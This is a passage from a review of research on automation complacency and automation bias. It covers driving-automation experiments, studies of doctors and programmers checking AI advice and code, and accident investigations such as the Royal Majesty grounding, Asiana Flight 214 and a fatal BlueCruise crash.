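In the first experiment, drivers quickly became inattentive. More than a third looked away from the road for over eight seconds at least once. One stared at the center of the steering wheel for almost 40 seconds, and another was asleep when the car reached the obstacle. These drivers fit the definition of complacency well, although their instructions had described the car as able to drive itself for the whole trip.

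The reminders largely fixed this. In the second experiment, nobody looked away for more than eight seconds. But 21 of the 76 drivers in the second and third experiments (28%) still hit the obstacle, although most of them were looking toward it. Reminding drivers to keep their hands on the wheel didn't help either. In the third experiment, 9 of the 30 drivers who got that reminder hit the obstacle, compared with 7 of the 30 who didn't, a difference that could easily be chance.

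Some drivers may have hit the obstacle because they trusted the car to avoid it. One said that they had almost steered around the bag but held back because they thought the car would do it. On a scale from 1 to 7, drivers who hit the obstacle rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided it. They gave the ratings after the event, though, so drivers who had just hit something may have reported high trust partly to explain why they hadn't acted.

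Most of these drivers saw the hazard but wrongly predicted what the car would do. Checking the road more often wouldn't have saved them, so strictly speaking their mistake wasn't complacency. Inagaki and Itoh would call it overtrust, and it also fits Endsley's point that people can take in information without understanding what it means for them.

Inattention probably still contributed to some of the crashes. In the third experiment, 6 of the 16 drivers who hit the obstacle glanced away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 3 of the 44 who avoided it.

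The experiments also had no group that drove the same route by hand. Some manual drivers would probably have hit an obstacle that appeared three seconds ahead, so automation probably doesn't account for all of the 28%. Drivers may also have held back because they knew they were in a test and had a safety driver in the car. Two of the five drivers who hit the bag in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene, and some said that hitting it probably wouldn't have been dangerous.

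Halfway through the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane, and 6 of the 16 drivers did nothing. The drift gave drivers evidence that the car made mistakes. Fifteen minutes later they reached the bag, and 5 still hit it. The 1993 experiment suggests that unreliable automation keeps people alert, but one drift may not be enough to do so, or it may not teach people to expect a different kind of failure.

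### More automation and worse recovery

If people recover poorly when automation fails, automating less of the job may help. In the 1995 experiment described earlier, Endsley and Kiris gave people a decision task with different amounts of computer help. When the help stopped working, people who had used full automation took longer to decide than people who had worked by hand. Those with intermediate levels of help were less affected.

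*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes a similar comparison in a simulated combat flight. With partial automation, the computer located and identified targets and the pilot decided when to release the weapon, while with full automation the computer did all of this. Pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task with partial automation, which may be because having a decision to make kept them more engaged.

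Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues tested it in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They divided work into four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A medical system, for example, might point out abnormal symptoms, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or give the drug through a pump. They ranked a system as having a higher *degree of automation* if it covered later stages or did more of the work within a stage.

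The experiments measured different things, from steering errors to the time people took to find a fault, and few reported the size of their effects in a comparable way, so the team used ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions once by degree of automation and once by how well people performed, counting two conditions as tied if their difference in performance wasn't statistically significant. They then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical), and averaged the results across experiments.

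| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation improved performance while the automation worked, but was associated with worse performance after it broke down. It was also associated with less awareness and somewhat less workload. The evidence is strongest for the benefit during normal operation. Of the nine experiments on performance after a breakdown, five found worse performance with more automation, and the rest found little or no effect or a slight benefit.

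The evidence for the costs is weaker than the summary suggests. The team used one-sided tests, which only look for an effect in the predicted direction. With the more common two-sided tests, the p-values would be about 0.06 for breakdowns and 0.10 for awareness, both above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. However, treating every non-significant difference as a tie hides real effects in small experiments, so the true relationship could be stronger than these results suggest.

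Six of the experiments included both systems that only helped people understand the situation and systems that also chose an action for them. In these experiments, the correlation for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The team concluded that the drawbacks of automation increase sharply once a machine starts choosing actions, and recommended keeping people involved in decisions where recovering from a breakdown is important.

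That recommendation is plausible, but −0.90 is much less impressive given that only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from Manzey's research group in Berlin. The number may be right, but other laboratories would need to reproduce it before designers could rely on it.

Engineers nevertheless learn about this trade-off. A lecture that NASA hosts for them lists it as a conclusion and adds that designers can reduce the problems by making it clearer what the automation is doing.

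### Does the trade-off hold for professionals?

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. Professionals might do better because they know the system, or worse because they have had years to get used to it.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. Eight crews of three worked through procedures for testing the plant's pressure relief system, once without automation and three times with a computerized procedure system that took over progressively more of the work. In each scenario, a valve failed to close.

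The results contradicted most of the predictions. Situation awareness increased with more automation. The crews' workload didn't fall as expected, and they handled the stuck valve about equally well in all conditions. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers of complex systems should be cautious about relying on results from simple laboratory tasks.

Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment wasn't a proper test, and raised five objections. Three of the four were on the meta-analysis team.

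Their main objection was that the lumberjack effect is about failures of the automation itself, but in this experiment the valve failed and the procedure system kept working. A system that helps crews manage faults would naturally help them with a failed valve. This is a good objection to the experiment as a test of the theory. It is a weaker reason to ignore the results, because in many real emergencies, such as the engine failure on the Boeing 747 in 1985, the automation works as designed and something else breaks.

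The second objection was to the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated the importance of eight measurements from the plant. An operator may know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. An operator who was confused about the plant at the end of a scenario could still have scored well, so the rise in awareness is probably the least reliable result.

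In support of their view, Wickens and colleagues also noted that the crews reported more problems with being out of the loop when they had more automation, a statistically reliable trend. Jamieson and Skraaning had given this trend little weight because performance didn't change. Self-reports are a weak substitute for performance data, but experienced operators may have noticed a risk that one fairly predictable fault didn't expose.

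The fourth objection was the small number of crews. In a simple comparison of two conditions with eight crews, researchers have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference only if the average difference is about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews. This is a very large effect, and the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one. The last objection was that the experiment didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show whether there was a trade-off.

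Two other features of the experiment could have hidden an effect. Each crew saw a stuck valve in all four scenarios, so after the first one they probably expected a fault. The crews also had no competing task, and people in the 1993 experiment monitored very well without one.

Jamieson and Skraaning didn't accept that a null result is uninformative, and they suspect that the lumberjack effect is trivially small outside the laboratory. They also disagree with the meta-analysis more generally. In an earlier exchange, they argued that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree, and that the behavior of complex systems is essentially unpredictable. If so, researchers can't work out how operators will perform in a power station by adding up results from simple tasks, and should instead study realistic work and draw design principles from it.

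The evidence doesn't settle the dispute. The nuclear experiment is too small and too different from what the theory describes to show that there is no trade-off. But the meta-analysis has very little data on professionals, and its result for breakdowns comes from only nine experiments. One of these was the study of air traffic controllers, which the meta-analysis counted as zero effect because the differences weren't significant. Wickens and colleagues agree that it is still an open question whether the effect applies to complex systems in real workplaces.

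### How laboratory failures differ from real ones

The biggest limitation of all these experiments is that the machines fail far too often. In the 1993 experiment, the more reliable computer missed a fault every five minutes. Volvo's drivers reached an obstacle after about 35 km. In Sweden, cars travel about 39 million km for every crash that causes severe or fatal injuries. Most hazards don't end in a serious crash, so drivers meet them much more often than that, but a driver supervising a good system could still go months without needing to prevent a collision.

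Experiments with frequent failures probably make people look more vigilant than they would be at work. Noticing one failure gives a person a reason to check again, and researchers often find that people who miss the first failure are better at noticing later ones. An average over 20 failures is therefore a poor guide to how people handle the first, which is often the only one that matters in an accident. The 1996 experiment came closer to working conditions, but half an hour is a short time to build up trust compared with years on the job.

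Other features of laboratory experiments make people seem worse at monitoring than they are at work. A student who misses a fault on a simulated gauge loses nothing, and may reasonably decide to concentrate on steering the marker. Researchers rarely calculate how often an ideal observer would have checked the gauge. Participants are also usually new to the system and lack the extensive training of pilots and plant operators.

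These biases run in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. An airline therefore can't use the 33% and 82% detection rates to estimate what share of autopilot faults its pilots will miss. Comparing the two rates is more useful, because both groups worked under the same artificial conditions. The comparison is good evidence that people monitor worse when they have other tasks and the machine behaves consistently, at least over a few hours.

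The experiments also cover a narrow range of failures. Kanaan and Donmez classified the failures in 93 studies of driving automation. Many of the studies used similar scenarios in which the driver had to take over, and only two used failures that arose from interactions between parts of a system, such as a faulty sensor that sends bad data to working software. Supervisors may find such failures much harder to recognize than a car that stops steering.

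Finally, most experimenters make their machines fail at random, whereas real machines often fail in circumstances that a supervisor can learn to recognize. A driver may learn that a car loses the lane in heavy rain or where road markings are worn, and watch more closely in those conditions and relax in others. Random failures have no pattern to learn, so these experiments may underestimate how well experienced supervisors handle familiar problems. They also can't show how those supervisors would handle a problem that had never happened before.

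## Experiments on people checking automated advice, including advice from AI

In the experiments described so far, a machine did a task and people had to notice when it failed. In many jobs, the machine instead gives an answer, such as a diagnosis or a piece of code, and a person decides whether to accept it. Unlike someone watching a process, who has to look at the right moment and often has no signal to do so, this person knows when the advice arrives and is already looking at it. The main question is whether they compare it with anything else.

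People make two kinds of errors with automated advice, both forms of automation bias. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the aid didn't point it out, as when a writer misses a typo that the spell-checker didn't flag. A *commission error* is following wrong advice, either without checking it or despite evidence against it, as when a writer accepts a wrong correction. Omission errors often involve complacency too.

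### Cockpit experiments

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots in simulated flights and attributed their errors to using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that, before the flight, the researchers reminded the pilots that the cockpit had five other indicators of an engine fire. During the flight, the warning system reported a fire that didn't exist, and virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

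The pilot study couldn't show how many errors the same people would have made without the aid. In an experiment described in *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, eighty students steered a marker, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map, and responded when any of four gauges entered a red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press, so their errors could be compared with those of the other half. Of the 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for six. The researchers told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always accurate.

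When the aid was silent, students who had it missed 2.44 of the six events on average (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. When the aid was wrong, students followed it 3.92 times out of six (65%), and nearly a quarter followed it all six times. They could have caught every error by looking at another part of the same screen.

The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. Each correct prompt added about 0.13 correct responses, and each missing or wrong prompt removed about 0.52. As a rough estimate, people would therefore do worse with an aid that failed on more than about 20% of events than with no aid. This assumes that people would rely on a less reliable aid just as much, which is doubtful, and that all errors matter equally, which isn't true in a cockpit.

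On average, the students underestimated the aid, thinking it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. So their mistake looks more like what Inagaki and Itoh call overreliance than overtrust. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. Skitka compared this to social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone.

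In a follow-up experiment with 144 students, pairs made about as many errors as people working alone, even though both members of each pair were responsible for monitoring. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction had no effect either. Teaching students about the two kinds of errors reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but didn't reduce omission errors.

### Wrong advice and missing advice

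Skitka's students made more commission errors than omission errors, but the aid failed them several times in each way, and they may have learned to expect it. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared the two kinds of error at the first failure. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated industrial process, and a control group did so without an aid. For the others, an aid gave perfect advice for several trials, which made them faster and more accurate and reduced their workload. Then, without warning, the advice either disappeared or was wrong.

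Both failures made people slower and less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice, which reduced it only modestly. This is probably because people who get no answer know they have to work one out, while people who get a wrong answer can accept it and stop there. However, the missing advice in this experiment was fairly easy to notice, unlike an alarm that stays silent during an emergency, so the result doesn't show that omission errors are generally less dangerous.

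### How much checking people now do

Programmers now do a lot of this kind of checking. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied 447 software engineers at Microsoft in October and November 2025 (*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, 2026). They found that 97.8% used AI to write code, 55% did so often or always, and 81% also used AI to review code.

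Many programmers also use coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run commands over many steps to complete a task. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, cite surveys by the programming site Stack Overflow in which 31% of developers used agents in 2025 and 59% in April 2026, though the later survey was smaller. They also cite an earlier finding that programmers using Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, spent about a fifth of their time verifying its suggestions.

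People who use coding agents have to check the agents' actions as well as their code, because a command can delete data without leaving any trace in the finished program. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Many said agents had reduced their workload but found supervising them mentally demanding. The developers volunteered and described their own habits, so the figures are rough.

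People can use a tool heavily without trusting it. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 84% of developers used AI tools or planned to, but more distrusted the output (46%) than trusted it (33%).

Reviewers may also ask less about machine-written code. According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), 31% of human reviewers' comments on human-written code were attempts to understand it, compared with 17% on code written by agents. Reviewers may think less about agents' code, or they may just have no colleague to explain it. In an experiment by Butler and colleagues, each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code, three of them with planted bugs, and the researchers randomly labeled some as written with AI. The label didn't change the engineers' ratings of the code or how many comments they wrote. Careless review is evidently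 not limited to work that people think a machine did, since some engineers left no comments even on code with bugs, and the researchers eventually required at least one.

### Doctors given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 that tested whether training protects doctors from bad AI advice. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an AI chatbot. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

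Physicians with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both had sound advice, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study that also measured how accurate its 223 health professionals were without AI. Correct AI advice greatly improved their accuracy, and incorrect advice made it significantly worse than it was without AI.

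The best evidence on the effect of experience comes from radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

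| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better than less experienced ones, but still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The drop in accuracy is larger than the harm from wrong suggestions, because the figures in the middle column include the help of a correct suggestion. The radiologists also saw far more wrong suggestions than a product good enough to sell would make.

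*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small study of 20 radiology residents, found an even stronger effect of experience. The odds of automation bias were about a tenth as high for the more senior residents. The researchers want larger studies to confirm this.

The studies above used planted errors or simulated advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used the actual answers, including the mistakes, of an AI system that searches medical texts and cites passages. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions, first alone and then after seeing the system's answer and sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Some of this gain may have come from thinking about each question twice, since no group reconsidered its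 answers without the AI.

The system was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, or one in eight. In 48 of these 92, the physician had started with the right answer, then kept it in 31 cases and gave it up in 17. Chanda and colleagues concluded that physicians weren't deferring indiscriminately.

Physicians kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought at least one cited passage supported the system's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought none did. They rated the passages after seeing the system's answer, so some may have judged a passage supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. An experiment would have to vary the quality of the citations to show whether the passages themselves influenced the physicians.

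### Programmers checking an AI's code

A programmer can usually test an answer before accepting it, so code should be easier to check than a diagnosis. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that made the supplied checks fail in two, and had a defect that the checks missed in two. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee correct code.

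Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). They had rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 they failed to fix. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. No group wrote the code by hand, so the experiment doesn't show how many bugs people would have left in without the agent.

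The researchers also recorded what people did before accepting the code, which shows why they failed:

| What happened in the 43 failures | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the actual one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect and misread it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

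In one task, the code the agent wrote to total a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal the error. A programmer could find it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero, but they had to think of that test themselves.

After seeing their results from the first half of the session, participants fixed 51% of silent defects in the second half, up from 28%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they chose the right checks more often and interpreted them better. Practice with the tasks could also explain some of the improvement.

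Some programmers may prefer to check assertions instead of the code itself. An assertion is a short statement of what the code should do, and it raises an error if the program's result breaks that rule. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) gave each of 86 Python programmers ten functions with AI-written assertions, half of which were wrong. The programmers accurately judged 74% of the correct assertions but 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in their judgments of both kinds.

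Suppose 10% of a model's assertions are wrong, and programmers accept 74% of the correct ones and 51% of the wrong ones. Their review would reduce the share of wrong assertions only from 10% to about 7%, and they would reject about a quarter of the correct ones.

Written explanations didn't improve the programmers' accuracy overall. Low-quality explanations made them less accurate than good ones did, and more confident than no explanation did. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and current models may make different mistakes. There were no human-written assertions for comparison, so people might judge a colleague's just as badly.

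Giving reviewers more AI help doesn't necessarily help them catch more serious errors. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written code reviews. The reviews changed where the developers looked and led them to find more minor problems, but they found no more of the serious ones and saved no time.

### Little over-reliance, and too little reliance

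Some studies found very few harmful errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without an AI model. They did worse with the AI in 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%), and only 12 of these met a strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. The numbers are low partly because the model was wrong only 120 times, and 12 is 10% of those cases. The pathologists still did much better than the radiologists, and a real product's errors may be easier to reject than planted ones.

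*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in real clinics. A classification analysis barely distinguished the notes of doctors who had the chatbot from those of doctors who didn't. Copying the chatbot's assessments should have made the notes differ, so this is good evidence against wholesale copying. The result is less informative about whether doctors would notice a wrong assessment.

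People also ignore good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial with physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine. Access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well by itself. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two later trials in which doctors improved with AI but still didn't reliably beat the AI working alone. This may be because doctors ignore good advice or don't always ask the model the right questions.

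The skin-condition study allows a more direct comparison between rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice, because every physician saw the AI's answer. In 171 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and the AI was right. The physician switched to the right answer in 110 of these and kept the wrong one in 61. Accepting bad advice created 17 errors. Physicians scored 82.6%, and would have scored 87.5% if they had copied every AI answer. That doesn't make copying a good policy, because a doctor who always copies can't correct the AI's errors, some of which could do far more damage than others.

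People can also accept advice quickly and check it later. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study in which developers accepted AI suggestions easily but kept only 52% of them. An experiment that records only the first decision would count some of these developers as over-reliant.

### How similar this is to complacency

In some of these experiments, a visible failure seems to have made people check more carefully for a short time. In the programming experiment, people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Similarly, students in the driving simulator watched the road more closely after their alert failed, then went back to relying on it. However, the group with a correct task in between had only six people, and detection was no better overall after a visible failure than before one.

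The main difference is that Skitka's students and the people in the 1993 monitoring experiment needed only to look at a gauge they knew was accurate, while a programmer who wants to know whether the code handles refunds has to design a test or read the code closely enough to work it out. In 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks, participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory one. Only the six who did none clearly fit the definition of complacency. The 23 who checked in a general way may have been careless or not known what to look for.

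Skill seems to matter more in checking advice than in monitoring, where experts become complacent too. Advanced programmers and very experienced radiologists did much better than beginners because they could recognize wrong answers. This is a problem for the common hope that AI will let less skilled people do harder work, since they are the least able to check its answers.

AI errors can also look just like correct answers. An attentive person can see that a gauge is frozen or a car is drifting out of its lane, but wrong code or a wrong diagnosis can be well written and come with a relevant citation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to AI as its output gets harder to verify, and that explanations don't consistently help.

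People use AI advice partly to save time, and checking it takes time. Participants in the programming experiment spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Suppose five extra minutes of checking always caught a defect. If one task in three has a defect, as in the experiment, people would spend 15 minutes checking for each defect they caught. If one in 50 does, they would spend more than four hours. Skipping the check may be sensible for a throwaway script, as Moray and Inagaki's argument about optimal checking would suggest, but four hours may be worth spending on a hospital's billing system. One participant said they had checked less because the tasks felt low-stakes, so the experiment may underestimate how carefully people check work that matters to them.

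## Accident investigations and studies of drivers on real roads

Accident investigators can't control conditions as experimenters do, but the people they study were doing real work or driving, often with equipment they had used for months or years. Other researchers record ordinary drivers on everyday trips, most of which end without an accident.

### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

At noon on June 9, 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston with about 1,500 people on board. A GPS receiver calculated the ship's position from satellite signals, and an autopilot used that position to steer along a programmed route.

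Less than an hour later, the cable to the GPS antenna came apart at its connection. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. It gave a few short beeps and displayed the letters "DR" in small type, and none of the officers noticed. Dead reckoning does not account for wind and current, which slowly pushed the ship to the west.

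The autopilot's designers hadn't programmed it to recognize that the receiver had lost the satellites. Its alarm for bad positions compared the receiver's position with the autopilot's own estimate. But both positions were now based on the same heading and speed, so they still agreed as the ship drifted, and the alarm never sounded.

For more than 30 hours, the officers on watch plotted the ship's position about once an hour. They took the position from the GPS receiver and compared it with the map on the radar display, which got its position from the same receiver. Loran-C, a separate system based on radio signals from shore, was working and would have revealed the error, but they didn't check it.

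On the second evening, the chief officer expected to pass a buoy at the entrance to the shipping lanes for Boston. A radar target appeared about when and where he expected it, and he took it for that buoy. It was almost certainly a different one, marking a wreck. The second officer, who took over from him, never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had. He later explained that the GPS showed the ship on course and that the radar might have missed the buoy. Lookouts reported lights that didn't belong on the planned route, and later blue and white water ahead. At about 10:25 p.m. the ship ran aground on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket, 17 miles off course. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost income came to about $7 million.

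The NTSB found that the probable cause was the watch officers' overreliance on the automated bridge system, the cruise line's failure to train them properly to use it, flaws in the system's design and operating procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on several signs that the ship was off course.

Whether the officers were complacent depends on what counts as a check. They looked at the ship's position dozens of times, but each time they compared GPS data with data from the same receiver. They made almost no independent checks, although comparing the GPS with Loran-C would have taken about a minute. By Moray and Inagaki's standard, they made far too few independent checks for a situation in which a missed error can put a ship aground. The missing buoy is a clearer case of automation bias, because the second officer had evidence against the GPS and explained it away. The GPS had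 worked well for the three years the ship had been in service, so the officers had good reason to trust it and little practice in noticing its failures.

### Asiana Flight 214

The *Royal Majesty*'s voyage was long and quiet, but the crew of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 lost track of their automation during a few busy minutes. On July 6, 2013, their Boeing 777 was approaching San Francisco in clear weather, with a captain new to the 777 at the controls and an instructor beside him. The aircraft was too high, and the captain selected an autopilot mode, expecting it to bring the aircraft down faster. Because the crew had already set a higher altitude in case they had to abandon the landing, the aircraft began to climb instead. The captain disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

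On the 777, that combination put the autothrottle, which normally holds the aircraft's speed, into a mode that did not. None of the pilots noticed the change. Over the last half minute, the speed fell from the target of 137 knots to a low of about 103. The crew tried to abandon the landing less than 100 feet up, but the tail hit the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died.

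The NTSB attributed the crew's poor monitoring of airspeed to expectations, high workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. It also criticized the complexity of the 777's automatic systems and the way Boeing and Asiana had explained them to pilots. The accident resembles the Strasbourg crash, in which the crew also lost track of which mode was active. It also fits the 1993 experiment's finding that people monitor worse when they have other tasks, since the captain was trying to correct the aircraft's height and line it up with the runway. But the NTSB could not determine how much each of the four factors mattered, and a tired, busy crew can also let airspeed fall in an aircraft with no autothrottle.

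### What drivers do when the car steers itself

Drivers who use partial automation have to monitor it without professional training. Some researchers study these drivers by recording their everyday trips. The NTSB reviewed this work in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), its final report on the two BlueCruise crashes. In numerous studies, drivers did more things unrelated to driving when they used partial automation than when they drove by hand. Reagan and colleagues found in 2021 and again in 2025 that drivers using it handled phones and in-car screens more. Gaspar and Carney in 2019, and Morando and colleagues in 2021, found that drivers' average and longest glances away from the road were both longer with partial automation.

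Better automation may make this worse. In the 2025 study, drivers using a later generation of one automaker's system, which could steer for longer without interruption, did considerably more things unrelated to driving than drivers using the earlier generation. This is roughly what Bainbridge would have predicted.

Drivers also often ignore the instruction to keep their hands on the wheel. In another 2025 study, by Mueller and colleagues, drivers got a first hands-off-wheel warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at highway speed. The system detected hands by the force on the wheel, so it may also have warned drivers whose hands were resting on it lightly.

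These comparisons probably exaggerate the effect of the automation, because drivers decide when to turn it on, and many do so on easy stretches of highway, where they might also pick up a phone while driving by hand. But a survey suggests that the automation itself changes what drivers consider acceptable. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, asked owners of cars from three manufacturers about their partial automation. Owners of all three said they were more likely to do other things while using it, and that this was safer than doing them while driving by hand. Between 12% and 52% of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating the system as fully self-driving.

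Ford saw some of these problems before it launched BlueCruise. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* draws on company documents to describe tests from 2018 and 2019. In the first, more than 40 people drove a Cadillac with General Motors' hands-free system on a highway in Michigan. One in four wrongly believed that the car would steer itself back if it left its lane after the automatic steering failed. Four in five missed the first signal to take the wheel, a flashing green light, but noticed later ones. Some drivers worried that the system would make them complacent.

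In a 2019 test of Ford's system in California, 60% of drivers had the same wrong belief about lane departures. When Ford simulated an event that required drivers to take over, 10% didn't respond to the first warnings. Ford says it then improved the dashboard graphics and messages, and that nearly all its test drivers understood the critical features after a single session. Ford's claim may well be true, but in Volvo's test-track experiment, drivers who had taken a class on the car's limits still hit the obstacle.

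### How BlueCruise depends on its driver

In both Ford crashes that the NTSB investigated, the car hit a stopped vehicle on a highway at night. Ford's BlueCruise system, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways, was poorly equipped to handle this hazard. Ford designed its cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it doesn't slow down for stationary vehicles, meaning those that the car's sensors have never detected moving. Sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and Ford was concerned that sudden braking for no reason would endanger other traffic. The owner's manual didn't mention this restriction.

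The cars also had automatic emergency braking, a separate system meant to stop the car if the driver doesn't react. But Ford told the NTSB that it wouldn't expect current systems of this type to respond to a stationary vehicle at highway speed at night. In these conditions, the driver was in practice the only protection against hitting a stopped car.

Ford relied on a camera on the steering column to keep the driver watching the road. If the driver looked away for five seconds straight, the car gave an alert. If the driver kept looking away, the alerts became more urgent, and eventually the car slowed down. But a glance at the road of just 0.2 seconds restarted the five-second count.

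### San Antonio

On February 24, 2024, at 9:48 p.m., a 44-year-old man was driving to Houston on Interstate 10, following the navigation system to a charging station. He had bought his Mustang Mach-E new and driven it almost 12,000 miles. BlueCruise was holding the car at just under 75 mph in a 70 mph zone. A Honda CR-V had stopped ahead of him in the middle lane.

The road was straight, lit and nearly empty, and an attentive driver could have seen the Honda from about 1,300 feet away, or 12 seconds at that speed. Shortly before, another driver, who was steering by hand, had changed lanes to avoid it.

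The Ford's driver received alerts for looking away 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. Since the first alert comes only after at least five seconds, he must have been looking away continuously from at least 13 to 8 seconds before impact. He was therefore looking away when the Honda came into view, and for about four seconds after that. The exact record of his gaze covers only the last five seconds:

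| Seconds before impact | Where he was looking | Approximate distance traveled |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Central screen | 153 feet |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 44 feet |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Central screen | 175 feet |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 44 feet |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Central screen | 110 feet |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 22 feet |

The Ford's driver looked at the road for one second out of five and never for longer than 0.4 seconds at a time. Neither he nor the car braked or steered. The crash killed the Honda's driver. The Ford's driver told police that he "saw a black thing, and that's about all", and later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention.

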